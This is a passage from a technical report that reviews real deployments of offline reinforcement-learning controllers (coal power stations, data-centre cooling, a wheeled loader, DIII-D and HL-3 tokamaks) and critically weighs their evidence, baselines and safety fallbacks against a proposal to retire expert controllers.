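This makes the change safer, but the agent does not fully replace the expert controller. The owner still has to maintain it and test every plant modification under both controllers. Because keeping it rules out any savings from retiring it, the savings have to come from better control.

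The fallback can also restrict how much the owner gains. The best agent in the temperature plant keeps the deviation within 0.2, so the owner might raise the set-point by 0.8 to increase production and still stay within the limit. The expert cannot hold that set-point and could let the deviation reach 1.2. Switching to the expert therefore also requires lowering the set-point, which reduces production each time.

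If the owner removes the expert controller, something else has to recover the plant when the agent fails. A simple physics-based controller could do this, if it is easier to verify and maintain than the old one. If only the safety function remains, every agent failure that could endanger the plant ends in a shutdown.

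## What happened on real plants and machines

Several research groups have trained agents on recorded data and used them on real equipment, including power stations, a data centre, a construction vehicle and fusion experiments. The longest uninterrupted run lasted two weeks and the shortest a tenth of a second. None of the groups reports permanently removing an old controller, and several of the published gains look smaller once you know what they were measured against.

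### Advice to operators in coal-fired power stations

In most coal-fired power stations, control is only partly automatic and depends heavily on the operators' experience. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learned from records of operators' work and went into service at four large stations in China. It was meant to burn coal more completely while limiting nitrogen oxide emissions. Modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90–94%, but the researchers estimate that a 0.5% gain on a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

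The logs covered one to two years of operation, with one record every 20 to 30 seconds, which typically left 1–2 million records for training. The researchers left out older records because the equipment had since changed or worn. They merged similar signals to reduce more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls to 100–170 state variables and 30–50 actions.

Their world model is a recurrent network whose structure follows the path of the coal. One part predicts the state of the mills that grind the coal. A second part uses the first part's internal state to predict the state of the furnace, and a third does the same for the steam circuit. This design builds in engineers' knowledge of which stage affects which, without requiring equations for the combustion. The model's prediction error was less than half that of an ordinary recurrent network. However, the paper reports only prediction errors,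 which do not show whether the model has learned the effect of each valve correctly.

The researchers did not fully trust the model, so their training algorithm, MORE, runs two checks on each imagined step before the agent can learn from it.

1. **Sensitivity.** The algorithm adds small random errors to the state and action and measures how much the prediction varies. If it varies too much, the algorithm discards the step.
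2. **Familiarity.** A second network estimates how common this combination of state and action is in the logs. A common combination keeps its full reward r, while a rare one receives

r̂ = r / (1 + κ(l − p)),

where p is the estimated familiarity, l is the threshold and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, a step that falls 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. The formula requires positive rewards, which the researchers used. With a negative reward such as −x², dividing would make unfamiliar states more attractive.

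The sensitivity check cannot detect an effect with the wrong sign. In the temperature plant, the (0.5, −0.5) model, in which heating cools the plant, varies less under such random errors than the correct model. Only the familiarity check, which keeps the agent close to what operators have already done, can protect against that kind of mistake. MORE still suited data of limited variety better than MOPO, the uncertainty-penalty method described earlier. On recordings of a walking robot controlled by a single partly trained policy, MORE scored 3,649, compared with 817 for MOPO.

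At the power stations, the agent only gave advice. A screen showed the current and recommended values of each control and marked the larger differences in red or yellow. During the tests, an operator adjusted the controls to follow the recommendations. The paper does not report how many recommendations operators declined, or how often they followed the advice outside the tests.

| Station | Load (megawatts) | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) |
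|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

Most of these tests lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the longest lasted about two hours. Each figure compares the highest efficiency during a test with the value at its start, which exaggerates the gain. If efficiency fluctuated around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would still be 0.23 points above the starting value on average.

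Other measurements suggest part of the improvement was real. In the 300-megawatt test at Langfang, unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%, and in the 200-megawatt test the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 °C to 128.1 °C. But the operators knew a test was under way, and the researchers did not compare the tests with an hour in which equally attentive operators worked without advice. The tests make a short-term improvement plausible but are too short to establish the yearly coal saving.

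### Direct control of data-centre cooling

Zhan later led a project in which the agent directly controlled the cooling equipment in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, each with a fan and a chilled-water valve. PID controllers normally run the units. The servers draw their cooling air from the cold aisles, where it must stay below 25 °C.

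The logs had one record every five minutes, for a total of about 180,000 over 20 months in Room A and about 140,000 over 15 months in Room B. Staff had rarely changed the temperature set-points, so the recorded fan speeds and valve positions covered only a narrow range.

To make the most of these data, the researchers built the layout of the room into their model. It is a graph neural network, in which each sensor and each cooling unit is a node. Links connect neighbouring sensors, and connect each unit to the sensors near it. The model compresses the state and action into two lists of numbers, z_s and z_a. A forward network f then predicts how z_s will change in the next step, and a reverse network g predicts the change if time ran backwards. Training penalises

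‖f(z_s, z_a) + g(z_s + f(z_s, z_a), z_a)‖²,

which is zero when the reverse network exactly undoes the forward prediction. The researchers call this time-reversal symmetry. In the temperature plant, if x = 0.5 and u = −0.2, the forward change is −0.15 and the reverse change should be +0.15.

Both the graph and the symmetry penalty reduced the model's errors over several steps. But the penalty cannot make up for variation missing from the logs. The (0.5, −0.5) temperature model also predicts a change of −0.15 here, and its reverse is just as exact.

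The agent did not train in imagined rollouts. It learned a value function Q from the recorded steps, using the model's compressed states, and chose its policy π to maximise

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − symmetry penalty.

The middle term keeps the agent close to the recorded action a. The weight λ is proportional to a setting α, so a higher α lets the agent depart further from the recorded actions. The study is therefore good evidence for offline training, but weaker evidence for training inside a world model.

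The reward penalised high temperatures, wide valve openings and the cube of each fan's speed, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Running a fan 10% slower cuts its power by 27%. The agent learned to slow the fans and open the valves slightly wider.

During the live tests, the agent sent new fan speeds and valve positions directly to the units every five minutes. The system averaged each command with the previous four, which smoothed the control but delayed it by about ten minutes on average. The data centre's operator first allowed the agent to control four units per room, then six, then all of them. By the end of 2024, it had run for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the researchers observed no thermal safety violations.

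The table shows the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

| Controller and period | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5 May | 4.42 | 6.03 |
| PID, 6 May | 4.32 | 6.04 |
| Agent on four units, 7 May | 3.62 | 5.16 |
| Agent on six units, 23–29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Agent on all units, 30 October to 12 November | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The researchers report energy savings of 14–21%. The 21% figure compares agent control in November with PID control in May. The season probably does not explain the whole difference, because server loads were similar and energy use also dropped clearly between the hours before and after the agent took over that autumn. Controlling four units was enough for most of the gain in both rooms, which supports giving an agent narrow authority first.

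The percentages cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. The savings amount to 0.6–1.2% of the servers' energy use. Opening the valves wider could have made the chillers and pumps use more energy, but the pump frequency and water temperature hardly changed.

The strongest evidence is a pair of 14-day runs on the same four units in Room B. The agent controlled the units from 17 June to 1 July 2024, and the PID controllers did so from 2 to 16 July. The units used less energy under the agent at every level of server load. Alternating the controllers in randomly assigned blocks would have ruled out some other difference between the two periods as the cause.

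The safety record is encouraging but short. By the earlier rule, 2,000 hours without a violation imply with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about one per 670 hours, or one every four weeks. This bound assumes that the same agent had the same authority throughout. Training encouraged safety only through penalties in the reward, and the researchers acknowledge that this may not be enough in some conditions.

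### Whether the cooling agent was tuned on live results

The paper does not make clear whether live energy use influenced the choice of α. Zhan and colleagues write that they tuned α between 2.5 and 10 "during our experiments" and used the best-performing model for long-term control. They also observed that raising α saved more energy, up to a point. Elsewhere, they say they chose models by evaluating them offline and inspecting their outputs before giving them control. If live energy use did influence the choice, the final agent depended on more than the logs. An owner who wants to repeat the result should ask how many settings the researchers tried on the live units, and in what order.

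They also experimented in a test room with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22 °C. They compared their agent with PID control, MPC and several other learning methods, running each for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the learned controllers, including one trained with conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic method mentioned earlier, used little energy but let the air get too warm. These are rare published examples of offline agents that failed on real hardware. The researchers' own agent used the least energy at every load and kept within the limit.

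The account comes from people with a commercial interest in the work. The company Global Data Solutions helped fund the study and employs several of its authors, and Zhan and colleagues use the project's web page to advertise jobs at an industrial AI start-up they are building.

Li, Rose and colleagues ran two live experiments on commercial cooling systems with a building-management company. They name evaluation, learning from offline data and satisfying constraints as the main challenges. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a policy in a simulator, because a policy learned online could overheat the servers or disrupt service. A simulator can also include conditions that are missing from the logs because the data centre has not yet experienced them. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data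 Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments, and that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

### A wheeled loader driven by an agent trained in a model

*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the proposal's training method. A wheeled loader is a construction vehicle that scoops up and carries soil or gravel. The researchers used a 23-tonne Caterpillar with a satellite positioning receiver, a steering-angle sensor and a motion sensor. No sensor measured the engaged gear or the hydraulic pressures, so they could not rely on accurate equations.

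The researchers recorded the machine 100 times a second and trained a recurrent network on the recordings. The data covered many operating conditions and types of ground, over a period long enough for the soil to change. They sought this variety to help the model generalise, so the recordings resemble a planned test programme more than logs of ordinary work. The paper does not say who or what drove the machine.

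When the model ran freely on recorded commands, its typical speed error was 0.40 m/s. When a simple feedback controller drove both the model and the machine, the difference fell to 0.19 m/s because the controller corrected the drift. An owner who tests a model only with the trusted controller running inside it could miss such errors.

The agent trained only in this model, using PPO, and then drove the real loader without further adjustment. It chose the direction of travel, the engine speed and when to brake, while a proportional controller still steered. In the first live test, the requested speed cycled between 2 m/s forwards and 2 m/s in reverse every 12.6 seconds. The agent followed about 1.3 seconds late with an error of 0.91 m/s, while a PID controller followed 3.8 seconds late with an error of 2.35 m/s.

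This comparison makes the agent look better than it should, because the PID controller did worse than a parked machine would have done. A loader that never moved would have had an error of 2/√2, or 1.41 m/s. Delay accounts for nearly all of the difference. If a controller reproduces the requested speed perfectly but τ seconds late, its error is

(4/√2) sin(πτ/12.6),

which gives 0.90 m/s for the agent's delay and 2.30 m/s for the PID controller's. A delay of 3.8 seconds is more than a quarter of the cycle, so the PID-controlled loader spent much of the test moving in the wrong direction.

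The second test, a production cycle under working conditions, is more informative. The researchers compared the agent with three PID controllers. The last column measures how much the engine command varied, and lower values mean smoother driving.

| Controller | Speed error (m/s) | Variation in engine command |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.511 | 0.111 |
| PID tuned for smoothness | 0.709 | 0.035 |
| PID tuned on the machine | 0.569 | 0.258 |
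| PID tuned in the learned model | 0.592 | 0.710 |

The agent's error was 10% lower than that of the best PID controller. Its engine command also varied less than half as much, which was the larger benefit because abrupt commands can damage the transmission. Whether smoother control justifies using an agent depends on the cost of transmission repairs, which the study did not measure.

In the complete system, a second agent, trained in the same learned model, proposes speeds and steering angles. A predictive safety filter checks the requested path four times a second and changes the speeds and angles if either half of the loader could hit an obstacle. The filter predicts the loader's response with two simple equations rather than the learned network. These equations are fitted to the real loader's behaviour under its speed and steering controllers.

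The researchers tested the filter by planning a path 0.75 metres from a wall. The loader is about 3 metres wide, so following that path exactly would have caused a collision. The filter kept the loader's side about half a metre from the wall, then returned the loader to the planned path.

Roullier and colleagues prove that the loader stays clear of obstacles as long as the error in the filter's predictions stays within a set margin. They took that margin from the largest error in their recordings, and a future error could be larger. The predictions also depend on the speed agent behaving as it did when the researchers fitted the equations, so they would be wrong if the agent reacted differently to a new kind of ground.

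### Fusion experiments and a lost plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a very hot plasma with magnetic fields, with the aim of producing energy from nuclear fusion. Each run, called a shot, lasts seconds and is expensive. Simulators are slow or inaccurate for many plasma properties, but laboratories have records of thousands of shots. These conditions are well suited to training an agent in a learned world model. The records are also more useful than most factory logs because physicists run shots with different targets, although many shots repeat nearly the same settings.

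In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) used 15,534 shots from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They believed theirs was the first tokamak feedback controller trained offline from past data. An earlier learned controller, on a Swiss tokamak, was trained in a physics simulator. Simulation works well for the plasma's shape but less well for its other properties.

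The agent controlled the neutral beams, which inject fast particles to heat the plasma and make it rotate. It trained with PPO in a set of neural networks that predicted the plasma's state 100 milliseconds ahead. The researchers did not penalise uncertainty, because they could only have tuned the strength of the penalty on the real device. On recent shots held back from training, the networks explained only 46% of the variance in plasma pressure, and they were overconfident.

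In the live pressure test, the agent raised the beam power and reached the first targets. It then overshot the last one, and the pressure began to oscillate. The plasma then lost confinement suddenly, which is called a disruption, and the agent lost all control. The researchers later found that, when the beams were heavily used, a fault in the set-up made the power change by more than the agent had requested. This may have caused the oscillation. Testing the interface with recorded or artificial commands might have revealed the fault before the live test.

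In a second test, the plasma's rotation mostly failed to follow its targets. The researchers had no time to run the existing controllers for comparison, but they expected them to track the pressure more reliably. The learned model was more successful when the researchers used it without feedback to choose fixed values for the beams' power and torque. The plasma then closely matched its pressure target. One shot of each kind is too little evidence to rank the methods, but the results show that a model can be good enough for planning even if the agent trained in it fails.

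### Four-tenths of a second on the HL-3 tokamak

*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with HL-3, a tokamak at a Chinese laboratory. The data came from 832 shots under PID control, recorded every millisecond. Because the model had to remain accurate over hundreds of steps, the researchers gradually replaced the recorded inputs with the model's own predictions during training, until it relied on those alone. Together with other improvements, this reduced the error by at least 59% compared with standard training.

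The model's range was still limited by its training data. When the researchers trained it on shots with a plasma current of up to 600 kiloamps, its prediction for a 700-kiloamp shot was 153 kiloamps off. Adding two to four shots at the higher current cut the average error by 90%. A plant owner planning to run at a new load could gain a lot from a few carefully supervised runs at that load under the old controller.

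The agent trained in the model for 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card. That speed is useful because ITER, the large international tokamak under construction, should be able to start a new shot every 30 minutes, while training in a physics simulator can take hours. The agent set the voltages of 17 magnetic coils 1,000 times a second, and a fixed limit stopped each voltage from changing by more than 20 volts per millisecond.

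The researchers did not adjust the agent after training. In one live shot, it controlled the plasma for 400 milliseconds, with a gradual transition at the start and end. The old PID controller had regulated only the plasma's current and position, while the agent also controlled four measures of the plasma's size and shape. Wu and colleagues describe the agent's control of position as on a par with PID, but give no numerical comparison.

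Another live shot tested targets that the agent had not seen in training. Within about 50 milliseconds of taking over, the agent had brought the plasma's shape close to the new targets. One shape measure reached 0.131 against a target of 0.128, and another reached 0.423 against 0.396. This run lasted 100 milliseconds.

These are the clearest demonstrations that an agent trained only in a model of logged data can directly control a complicated real system. But the researchers describe the agent as working alongside PID control in the longer shot, so it is unclear how much the old controller contributed. They also mention a series of live experiments but describe only two in detail, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

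### Later work on plasma rotation

The DIII-D researchers returned to rotation with more data and a harder target. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues trained 25 networks on about 18,000 past shots and used a different one for each imagined rollout. The agent had to use the neutral beams, microwave heating and gas injection to control how fast the plasma rotates at every distance from its centre. Existing controllers regulate only the average rotation.

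Before the live test, the researchers compared 13 learning methods in the same networks. PPO had the lowest tracking error (29.5, compared with 36.5 for a cloned policy and 84.6 for MOPO). They concluded that pessimistic penalties had made the other methods too cautious. That may be right, but they scored PPO in the same networks it had trained in.

They also accepted a known difference between training and operation. The networks learned from carefully reconstructed measurements that are not available during a shot, so the agent received faster, noisier estimates on the tokamak. An attempt to train on those estimates had failed because of the noise, and the researchers therefore added random errors to the agent's inputs during training. They then ran the agent on DIII-D and describe the results as promising.

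A further study from DIII-D, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), acknowledges the plasma control team's help with another deployment. Each trial still lasts only seconds, in a laboratory where losing the plasma is a recognised risk. A chemical plant runs for months and could not accept a similar failure as part of an experiment.

### How close the cases come to the proposal

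The first table compares what happened in the live tests.

| Case | How the agent trained | Longest reported run | Protection that remained | Baseline and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power stations | Logs and filtered imagined rollouts | About 2 hours | Operators made every change | Start of each test; efficiency peaked 0.31–0.65 points higher |
| Data-centre cooling | Logged steps, using a learned model's compressed states | 14 days | PID controllers, which ran again between tests | PID at other times; cooling units used 14–21% less energy |
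| Wheeled loader | Imagined rollouts | One production cycle | Safety filter in the complete system | Best of three PID controllers; speed error 10% lower |
| DIII-D pressure | Imagined rollouts | One shot | Most other settings copied from an earlier shot | No baseline; ended in a disruption |
| HL-3 plasma shape | Imagined rollouts | 0.4 seconds | PID before and after, and a limit on voltage changes | No numerical baseline; reached most shape targets |
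| DIII-D rotation | Imagined rollouts | Seconds | Conditions based on an earlier shot | No existing controller for the full task; described as promising |

The proposal also requires that the agent learn only from passive logs, that nobody tune it on live results, that it control the plant directly, and that the old controller be removed.

| Case | Passive logs only | No live tuning | Direct control | Old controller removed |
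|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power stations | Yes | None reported | No, advice only | No |
| Data-centre cooling | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Wheeled loader | Probably not | Yes | Yes, speed only in the direct comparison | No earlier automatic controller described |
| DIII-D pressure | Yes, from past experiments | None reported | Yes, beam power only | No |
| HL-3 plasma shape | Yes, from past experiments | Yes | Yes | No |
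| DIII-D rotation | Yes, from past experiments | Researchers chose the method before the live test | Yes | No earlier controller for the full task |

No case meets all four conditions. HL-3 comes closest in method, but its agent was in control for less than half a second at a time. The data-centre study comes closest in duration and setting, but its agent never trained in imagined rollouts, and its researchers may have used live results to tune it. The four-legged robot described earlier relied on simulated data, and the warehouse agents behind the original proposal ran only in simulation.
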